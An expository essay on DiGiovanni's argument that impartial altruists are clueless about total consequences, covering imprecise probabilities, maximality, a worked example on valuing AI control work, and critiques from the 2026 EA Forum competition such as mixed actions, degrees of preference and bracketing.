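The usual model of an imprecise belief is a representor, a set of probability functions. Suppose an action gains 100 if a hypothesis H is true and loses 100 if it is false, while doing nothing is worth 0. If H has probability p, the action's expected value is 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100. If your representor includes every p from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value runs from −20 to +20.

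DiGiovanni compares actions by maximality, under which one action beats another only if it has the higher EV on every probability function in the representor. Here neither the action nor doing nothing beats the other, and they are not equally good, so they are incomparable. Adding a sure gain of 1 to the action moves its EV range to −19 to +21, but the two options are still incomparable. If p had been exactly 0.5, the extra 1 would have made the action better than doing nothing.

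The improved action is better than the original because it is worth 1 more whatever p is. Two actions can therefore be comparable even when their ranges overlap. They are incomparable when the *difference* between them is positive under some probability functions and negative under others.

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) imagines someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, but careful developers might obey it while reckless ones carried on. After much thought, this person cannot say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Then an open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. Every probability function in the representor should shift a little towards the pause, but DiGiovanni thinks this person would still have no idea whether it would raise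 or lower the risk.

Michael Dickens, who wrote one of the 2026 critiques, cannot imagine being in that position. He thinks that if neither case looks stronger, he must find them equally strong. He admits that he might still waver after the extra signatures, but only because each further bit of thinking moves his probability more than 6,000 signatures do. DiGiovanni argues that an imprecise belief is different from a forecast of where more thinking would lead, because even after unlimited reflection, the evidence might not support one exact probability.

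His main argument for imprecision is that exact numbers are often arbitrary. An appendix written mostly by Clifton gives the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. If you know nothing else, how likely is the next cube to have a side of half a metre or less? The answer is 1/2 if you spread your probability evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if you spread it over face areas, and 1/8 if you spread it over volumes. The evidence doesn't favour any of these answers.

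DiGiovanni concedes that the end points of a range are arbitrary too. He thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number, and that no formal model could fit our vague standards of reasoning exactly. He also doesn't think it helps to average the probability functions, giving more weight to those that feel more plausible, because someone would have to choose the weights. Nate Soares has pointed out that you would name a number if someone held a gun to your head. DiGiovanni answers that you might not believe the number you gave under duress.

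The cube example shows that ignorance does not always determine which probability to assign. It is a weaker argument against someone who has studied a question for years and whose estimate reflects evidence they can't fully articulate. The case against that person's estimate depends on an empirical premise about how reliable their judgement can be.

### Do exact probabilities lead to better decisions?

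Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman, who both write about how to do the most good, object that people decide better when they commit to exact probabilities. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) consider four things "better" could mean here.

Never leading to a sure loss is a weak test of a good method, because almost any set of beliefs can pass it. Converging on good results in the long run is another possible standard, but that takes unlimited attempts and feedback on the results we care about, and nobody gets a second try after a permanent catastrophe. If we choose a method because it has worked before, we need a reason to think that whatever made it work still applies. If we choose one because it recommends what already seems right, we are no longer judging it by its consequences. DiGiovanni adds that testing methods on a sample of problems doesn't remove the difficulty,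 since someone still has to decide how likely each kind of problem is.

Beliefs must therefore rest partly on principles that we accept for other reasons, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. This defeats the claim that precision *demonstrably* wins. It doesn't show that precision is wrong, because a precise Bayesian can appeal to principles too. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that we can only ask which principles seem most compelling on reflection.

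In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. His argument is a variant of the diachronic Dutch book, in which a series of bets exposes a flaw in someone's beliefs. Suppose you have the earlier representor, which puts H between 0.4 and 0.6, and are offered two bets in turn. The first wins 11 if H is false and loses 10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of 1. Yet each bet alone has an EV between −1.6 and +2.6, so maximality allows you to turn both down.

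Clifton and DiGiovanni's solution is to choose between whole plans. Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both on every probability function, so you rule that plan out at the start. If you then refuse the first bet, you have to take the second. Critics can object that a bet you have already refused should not affect what you do now. DiGiovanni finds that principle much less plausible than his own normative premise. He also treats the rationality of ideal agents as a separate question from what people with our limitations should believe.

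### Putting a value on outcomes we can barely picture

To apply imprecise probabilities to unawareness, DiGiovanni defines an action's unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV). He starts with all the hypotheses we are aware of and adds a "catch-all" for everything else. He then divides each into more detailed versions, w, and gives each version a value, v(w). If P is the representor, the UEV of an action s is the set of all the EVs it can have:

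UEV(s) = { Σ p(w | s) v(w) : p in P }

DiGiovanni uses this calculation to explain what an impartial comparison would have to take into account, though nobody has to do it in practice. DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect the resulting range to be extremely wide.

One difficulty is that we know very little about the catch-all, the possible consequences we haven't thought of. Suppose you support a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, and then realise that public sympathy for AIs could help misaligned ones take power. That discovery should affect your view of what else you have missed. To work out by how much, you would need to know how likely you were to come across this idea under each hypothesis about what remains undiscovered. The ideas we come across are also not a random sample, because they depend on our interests, the people we talk to and which part of the universe we can see.

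The other reason is that the hypotheses we *have* thought of remain coarse however finely we divide them. We could sort futures by how hard it is to recognise sentience, how much sympathy the public has for AIs, and so on. Ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 categories, but each would still contain some futures in which the campaign does great good and others in which it does great harm.

DiGiovanni also points to past reversals. Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI seemed clearly good, but they may have helped inspire the founding of the laboratories now racing to build it. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a medieval altruist who cared about the distant future and might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without considering the value of science.

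### Do unknown effects cancel out?

Our actions change who is born, and MacAskill argues that the chance of doing unexpected harm this way cancels out the chance of doing unexpected good, so we can return to the effects we can estimate. Greaves reasons the same way about simple cluelessness, but DiGiovanni rejects this reasoning for the catch-all. Even if the catch-all had seemed perfectly balanced before you learned that sympathy could help misaligned AIs, the discovery would give you some reasons to be more pessimistic about it and perhaps others to be more optimistic. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these reasons were equally strong.

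The commenter Robi Rahman called this great news, since anyone who knows which way their estimate is biased can correct it. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear, which is not the same as having no correction to make. He repeated in September that we are clueless because of consequences about which we have ambiguous information, not those about which we have none.

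Dickens defends cancelling out with a simpler case. Alice has two hidden piles of objects, and Dickens must guess which is heavier. She is right-handed, which might favour the right pile, but she reads from left to right, which might favour the left. Dickens thinks it is reasonable to expect the piles to balance. If Alice then shows him a pebble from the left pile, he leans towards thinking the left pile is heavier, because an object drawn at random is more likely to come from the heavier pile.

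A commenter replied that the pebble isn't a fair test because the information it adds may outweigh everything you knew before. If a light breeze instead blew some dust from one pile to the other, and you would then bet on the pile that gained it, you must have treated your earlier reasons as exactly balanced. That seems perfectly sensible for two piles, and the intuition supports Dickens's view. To resist it in larger cases, DiGiovanni needs the conflicting reasons to be weighty as well as hard to compare.

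### A worked example: AI control

DiGiovanni tests his claims on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. In the sequence, he divides possible futures into four categories and gives rough ranges for how valuable each would be and how AI control work might change its probability.

| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Rogue AI locks in its values and colonises space** | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
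| **Benevolent humans do so** | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| **Malevolent humans do so** | whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| **Anything else** | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The net effect is the sum of each change in probability multiplied by the value of that future. Suppose control work makes a rogue AI future 0.02 less likely, a benevolent human one 0.01 more likely, a malevolent one 0.001 more likely and the rest 0.009 more likely. Let their values be 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0. The net effect is

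−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, the result falls to −0.0122. With the other numbers unchanged, the work does good only if that future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue AI future, because just half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans. So even if 0.2 seems absurdly low for a future run by kind people, a higher value wouldn't necessarily make the result positive.

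The sign of the net effect can also change when the values stay fixed. Suppose a rogue AI future is worth 0, a benevolent one 0.6, a malevolent one −0.1 and anything else 0.5. If control work raises the probability of the benevolent future by 0.01 and the malevolent one by 0.005, and lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.005 and the rest by 0.01, the net effect is +0.0005. But control measures might make companies complacent, which could raise the probability of rogue AI by 0.005 instead. If the probability of the rest then falls by 0.02 and the other two changes stay the same, the net effect is −0.0045.

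DiGiovanni calls the ranges wild guesses. The ranges show how easily the sign can change, but not that a reasonable person must take all these combinations seriously. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that even an imprecise belief should undermine the case for this kind of work. They think no reasonable representor contains a probability function on which reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly underestimates how often such work could backfire. They disagree about which probability functions belong in the representor, and the formal model does not specify which ones do.

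Readers have raised similar doubts about less direct work. Elias Schmied was sceptical that the risks of promoting wisdom and cooperation could outweigh the obvious benefits. DiGiovanni answered that the downsides may well be unlikely, but that the far-future benefits are so indirect that we should consider them similarly unlikely. He added that greater knowledge can do harm when people with different goals have it.

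### Are our intuitions better than chance?

We may not need a model to compare consequences. Lewis observes that good forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, often without much analysis, and infers that a similar process should give us better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do more good.

DiGiovanni agrees that this is some evidence, but he doubts how far it applies to our actions' total consequences. Forecasters get feedback on wars and elections, but nobody has checked a forecast about the welfare of the whole cosmos. Comparing two actions also means estimating many quantities at once, including tiny changes in the probability of rare events, so modest imprecision in each can add up to a lot. Intuitions can also be systematically wrong. In a well-known result of Philip Tetlock's, for example, undergraduates forecast worse than chance.

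DiGiovanni sees reasons to expect our intuitions about the far future to track the truth, and reasons to expect them to track something else, such as which possibilities we find interesting. He sees no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other, though he does not claim that the intuitions are worse than chance overall. Even if they were slightly better than chance, an intuition is only one more piece of evidence, and it might be too weak to make two actions comparable, just as the sure gain of 1 was too small in the earlier example.

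Dickens sees a continuum from dice through geopolitics to the far future, with no natural place to draw a line. Forecasters also face events they haven't thought of, and next year will differ from every year on record. If their past success is evidence about next year, he argues, it should be at least weak evidence about more distant outcomes. DiGiovanni can accept the continuum, but he needs the evidence to become so weak at some point along it that other considerations swamp it.

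### Would the argument make us clueless about lunch?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people also lack precise models and overlook possibilities in everyday decisions, yet presumably we are not clueless about those. DiGiovanni discusses the decision to eat a sandwich. You can't list every way it might harm you, but you understand food well enough to be confident that it won't, and you have eaten many meals safely. If you care only about nearby effects, any reasonable way of filling in the missing details supports eating it. He thinks options become incomparable when the answer starts to depend on *arbitrary* choices about those details.

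Dickens replies that we can't check this threshold. Unawareness concerns whatever our models leave out, so we can't measure how much of it there is in the sandwich case or compare that with the far future. He also thinks we can have good reasons without being able to state them, as when mathematicians correctly sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it.

In September, DiGiovanni clarified that he thinks the two cases differ only in degree, with imprecision much more severe for impartial comparisons than for local ones. He recognises that people don't have representors in their heads and that he has no formal way to measure how imprecise a belief should be. But he thinks a critic would have to show that informal judgements about imprecision are arbitrary.

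That reply rests on a judgement about degree, and it is slightly awkward for him because he relies on an informal sense of how little we understand about the cosmos while rejecting other people's informal sense that their work does good on balance. He can defend the difference by citing observable facts, such as the lack of feedback and the record of reversals. Those are good reasons to distrust confident estimates of cosmic impact, but he needs a further judgement to conclude that *no* pair of actions is comparable, including pairs that nobody has examined closely.

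DiGiovanni is not certain of that conclusion. When a reader asked in July 2026 whether humans would always be clueless, he answered that we are "probably" clueless at present about how any two actions compare from an impartial point of view. He thought we might plausibly be able to compare some actions if we had far more evidence and better models of the cosmos, but he expected such evidence to be very hard to get.

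## Can impartial altruism guide action when consequences cannot be compared?

Suppose DiGiovanni is right that we can't compare the total consequences of any two actions. Under maximality, an impartial altruist may then take either one, but can't justify the choice by its total consequences. A common objection is that we may as well follow our best guess, since we have to do something. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give us a reason to choose any particular option.

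The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) argues that a series of trades can exploit people whose preferences have gaps. Suppose you can't compare a painting with a violin, and a difference of $1 wouldn't change that. You may swap your painting for the violin, then give up the violin and $1 to get the painting back. You end up with the painting and $1 less. Clifton and DiGiovanni's reply to Elga, that you should choose between whole plans, works here too, because keeping the painting is clearly better than making both trades.

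Caspar Hare (2010) poses a harder problem. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the painting and which gets the violin, then adds $1 to the left box. The left box seems the obvious choice, but you know that if you could see inside, you would have no preference between the boxes, whichever held the painting. Preferring the left box therefore conflicts with deferring to a better-informed version of yourself. Christian Tarsney and colleagues (2025) derive a related conflict for choices that affect several people. One could reply that a better-informed self who can't compare the options has no verdict for you to defer to. This reply is slightly awkward for DiGiovanni because his normative premise also appeals to an idealised self, although he says his argument doesn't strictly depend on deferring to it.

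### The 2026 competition

In June 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the forum received 76 essays. First prize was $2,500, and two essays shared second place with $1,500 each. The judges didn't award the "outlier" prize of up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique, saying that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. That prize remains open.

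The three judges were DiGiovanni, Clifton and Andreas Mogensen, and Clifton's employer, Macroscopic Ventures, funded the prizes. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), Mogensen had argued that cluelessness and maximality together are hard to reconcile with many of the priorities that effective altruists propose. All three judges had already defended similar ideas, so their decision to withhold the large prize is weak evidence that the argument is sound, and their detailed comments are more informative.

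### A coin flip that beats a sure thing

In the winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) imagines a proposition X about which you are so clueless that your representor includes probabilities below 1% and above 99%. You can choose an action that saves 100 lives if X is true, one that saves 100 lives if X is false, or one that saves one life for certain. The table shows how many lives each action saves in expectation.

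| | X is 0.5% likely | X is 50% likely | X is 99.5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Save 100 if X is true** | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| **Save 100 if X is false** | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| **Save 1 for certain** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Toss a coin between the two bets** | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither bet beats the certain rescue on every probability function, so the normative premise doesn't allow you to c-prefer either bet to it. But the certain rescue is never the best option, and choosing it seems wrong even if only consequences matter. Thornley concludes that the premise is probably false.

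He also argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Suppose you toss a fair coin and bet on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails. If X has probability p, you save 0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50 lives in expectation, whatever p is. This *mixed action*, which leaves the choice to a lottery, beats the certain rescue on every probability function, so you are justified in c-preferring it. DiGiovanni could say that his empirical premise covers coin flips, but then the example would count against that premise instead.

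The result is general. Call an action *nowhere-optimal* if it doesn't have the highest EV on any probability function in the representor. Under standard assumptions, some mixed action (a lottery over actions) then has a higher EV than it on every function in the representor. To see why, imagine a game in which you pick a lottery and an opponent picks the probability function on which your lottery does worst relative to the nowhere-optimal action. You win if your lottery has the higher EV. If the opponent had to pick first, you could always win, because every function ranks some other action higher. By the minimax theorem, the order of play makes no difference, so some single lottery wins against every function.

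Conversely, if an action has the highest EV on even one function, no other action can beat it on every function. Thornley therefore proposes that choosing a nowhere-optimal action is wrong and choosing one that is uniquely best on some function is permissible. You could find such an action by using the probabilities you would give if forced to name some. He wrote that this takes us almost back to maximising EV, but later accepted that "almost" might be an overstatement, since being best on some function is a much weaker recommendation.

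Thornley suggested identifying nowhere-optimal actions by comparing an action with its "flanking variants". For example, a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation would be compared with donations of $4.99 and $5.01. To conclude, just by reflecting on your evidence, that $5 is better than both, you would need to believe that something special happens at exactly $5. A commenter pointed out that failing this test doesn't make an action nowhere-optimal, since $5 might tie with its neighbours. Thornley agreed that the test doesn't work. He instead asked directly whether reflection could lead you to rank an action first or joint first, which he admits is much harder to answer.

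Clifton called the argument neat but had three doubts about it:

- Being best on one probability function is thin support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton doesn't think such support should override other plausible moral views. Thornley replied that an action can be wrong by the impartial comparison and still permissible overall.
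- We have so many possible courses of action that we may not be able to tell which ones are nowhere-optimal.
- It seems odd to have to prefer the coin flip, because you know that once the coin lands, you will no longer prefer the bet you are left with to the certain rescue.

The last doubt resembles Hare's problem. Clifton suggested enlarging the representor until your present expectations match what you expect to think later. This would mean adding probability functions on which X is almost certainly false if the coin lands heads. Thornley objected that reflection would never lead you to believe that the outcome of a fair coin flip is so closely tied to X.

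Thornley also pointed out a stranger consequence of his own view. In the example, a lottery with a 90% chance of saving nobody and a 5% chance of yielding each of the two bets saves five lives in expectation on every function. On his view, you should therefore prefer the lottery to saving one life for certain.

His argument shows that imprecise beliefs can rule out some options even when no two of the original options are comparable. But without a workable test, it is of little help with real decisions.

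### Preferring an action to some degree

Magnus Vinding, who writes about ethics, shared second place. He entered under a pseudonym because he had dealt with all three judges before. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) argues that maximality gives too much weight to a single outlying probability function. Suppose some beings face a lifetime of torture, and the expected effect of an action ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality doesn't favour the action over doing nothing. But if slight evidence moved the bottom of the range to a tiny reduction in torture, maximality would favour the action.

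Vinding thinks that we should instead prefer actions to a greater or lesser degree. One simple measure, which he offers only as an illustration, uses the midpoint and half-width of each action's EV range:

degree to which A is better than B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

If A ranges from −10 to 30 and B from −12 to 20, their midpoints are 10 and 4 and their half-widths are 20 and 16. A is better to degree 6/36, or about 0.17. With ranges of −1 to 100 and −100 to 1, the degree is 0.98. If one action beats the other on every probability function, it is fully preferred.

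This measure always gives some weight to a benefit we are sure of. If an action certainly does 1 unit of good and has later effects worth anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000, it scores 0.001 compared with doing nothing, which slightly favours the action.

Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both actions can reverse the measure's ranking of them. Vinding gave an example with four probability functions.

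| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| **A plus background** | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| **B plus background** | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

A is better to degree 0.5 without the background, and B is better to degree 0.5 with it. Vinding replied that this reversal may be reasonable if we care about the range of total outcomes, and that it happens only where maximality gives no ranking. Clifton prefers to use the midpoint of the *differences* between the actions, which the background can't affect, and this ranks A and B equally here. But this rule can rank three actions in a cycle.

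Mogensen took the criticisms of maximality seriously but asked what a graded answer means, since whether to prefer A to B looks like a yes-or-no question. DiGiovanni also had some sympathy with the criticisms, but he worried that the degrees would be hopelessly vague, because he saw no reason to think that the top of a realistic range is further from zero than the bottom. Clifton had a similar concern.

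DiGiovanni's account of what belongs in a representor helps explain this worry. In a July 2026 question-and-answer thread, *AMA*, he suggested setting probabilities much as a precise Bayesian would, but including all the candidates whenever the choice between them seems arbitrary. This procedure doesn't produce sharp endpoints from which to calculate a midpoint.

Vinding recommends doing research that improves our estimates, and building up money and committed people for later use. DiGiovanni replied that any concrete plan to do this could have large side effects, for example on which values come to control the future. Vinding answered that such effects weaken the case for a plan but don't eliminate it, and that much of a plan's value comes from the ability to act on future discoveries. In the July thread, DiGiovanni said he suspected we would still be clueless even with a good theory of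 how social movements shape technology. He thought advanced AI might overcome the problem, but might not if some relevant facts about the universe can never be learned.

Vinding's criticism is convincing when nearly all the probability functions agree on which option is better. But if DiGiovanni is right about how hard the opposing considerations are to weigh, replacing maximality won't help much, because the dispute will then be about whether the functions clearly lean toward one option in any real case.

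### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Another response is bracketing, which Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé proposed in 2025. Instead of comparing total consequences, we decide by the consequences we can weigh and set aside those we are clueless about. If you know that bednets will protect children from malaria but have no idea about their effects on the far future, you can donate for the children's sake.

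The theory has to specify which consequences to set aside. In *bottom-up* bracketing, we determine which option is better for each person, ignore everyone for whom there is no answer, and add up the effects on everyone else. In *top-down* bracketing, we find the largest groups of people whose combined welfare we can compare across options. These methods can give different verdicts. In the following example, you have no idea how likely event e is, so your representor includes every probability from 0 to 1.

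| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 1 | 10 if e, otherwise 0 | 0 if e, otherwise 10 | 11 |
| **Option B** | 0 | 0 if e, otherwise 20 | 20 if e, otherwise 0 | 20 |

A is better for person 1. It is better for person 2 only if e is more than two thirds likely, and for person 3 only if e is less than one third likely, so bottom-up bracketing excludes both people and selects A. Top-down bracketing can compare the total welfare of all three people, and it selects B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because B produces more welfare whatever happens.

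The other joint second-place essay, *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), disagrees, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. On this view, an altruist should choose A, because Person 1 can object to B and nobody else has grounds to object to either option. The essay also gives an example with infinitely many people, one at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone gains 100, everyone is better off, but an anonymous list of welfare levels doesn't change, because there is still exactly one person at each level.

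Mogensen doubted that A is worse for nobody. If we use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 under B, then A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, who would get nothing. The verdict therefore depends on how we identify people.

DiGiovanni said the essay moved him towards the bottom-up version, although he thinks moments in a person's life may be better units than whole people. Like Clifton, he doubts that this version can guide action. Bednets are probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't tell how these effects balance.

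The difficulty is worse for people who will exist only if we act in a certain way. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if you choose A and will never exist if you choose B. If we count not existing as zero welfare, A is better for Alice, so we must include her in the calculation. We must also include vast numbers of other possible people, some of whom count in favour of A and others in favour of B, and the total is indeterminate again. Impartial Partially replies that someone who never exists has no level of welfare, but agrees that if Alice's life would be terrible, this must count against A. The author accepts that either choice is permissible when such reasons conflict and we can't measure them. The essay defends a way of thinking about these choices but leaves open which kind we actually face.

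Clifton has suggested bracketing by regions of space and time instead of by people. He thinks this has a much better chance of guiding action, but he also thinks that such regions don't matter morally, which makes this version hard to justify. Bracketing by people is easier to justify but may not give much guidance.

### Bracketing moral views

In October 2025 DiGiovanni proposed applying the same idea to moral views, which he calls *metanormative bracketing*. He worried that cluelessness would prevent us from condemning even obvious wrongs. Kicking a puppy might outrage an onlooker who then works harder on AI safety, and we can't tell whether that would make a catastrophe more or less likely. An impartial altruist then couldn't say that kicking the puppy is worse than leaving it alone.

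Your other moral views may not settle the question if you combine them with the impartial view in the usual way, by averaging. Suppose you give a weight of 0.9 to an impartial view on which the kick is worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000, and 0.1 to a view on which it is worth −10. The average runs from −901 to 899, so the kick is still incomparable with doing nothing.

DiGiovanni looks for the largest sets of views that give a verdict when combined. Here, adding the impartial view would leave you without a verdict, so you set it aside and leave the puppy alone. His method still accounts for how much is at stake. Suppose you are 51% sure that shrimp hardly matter morally. If each view had a vote in proportion to your confidence in it, you would eat them for a small pleasure, despite the serious harm you might be doing. Under DiGiovanni's rule, that possible harm can outweigh the pleasure.

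The result may depend on how you divide up your moral views. If you count a view that favours the far future separately from one that favours the near term, either might decide the matter, but if you treat them as one view, it might give no verdict and be set aside. An entry listed on the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) argues that the theory needs a rule for dividing views, and that such a rule would defeat DiGiovanni's case for focusing on the near term. *Impartial Partially* points out that DiGiovanni defends setting a view aside by arguing that it gives no grounds for complaint against either option, yet his rule can keep that view if combining it with others produces a verdict.

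DiGiovanni thinks metanormative bracketing favours acting on near-term consequences, but he is unsure, because views that focus on the far future may have more at stake.

### What can still guide us

DiGiovanni's argument applies to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, so he doesn't conclude that nothing we do matters. Rules such as avoiding dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can guide us even if we are clueless about total consequences.

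He also thinks that what critics should do depends on where they believe the argument goes wrong. Someone who thinks we can estimate total consequences should take in as many strange and remote considerations as possible. Someone who thinks only cautious steps, such as saving money until we know more, escape the problem should take those steps and drop popular projects that rely on arbitrary judgements.

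This leaves open how DiGiovanni would justify CLR's research on AI conflict. The research aims to prevent suffering on a vast scale, so it seems to depend on the kind of far-reaching comparison he considers unjustified. He doesn't address the question in the July thread. Compassion might justify the research, but his tentative preference for near-term consequences seems to favor other work.
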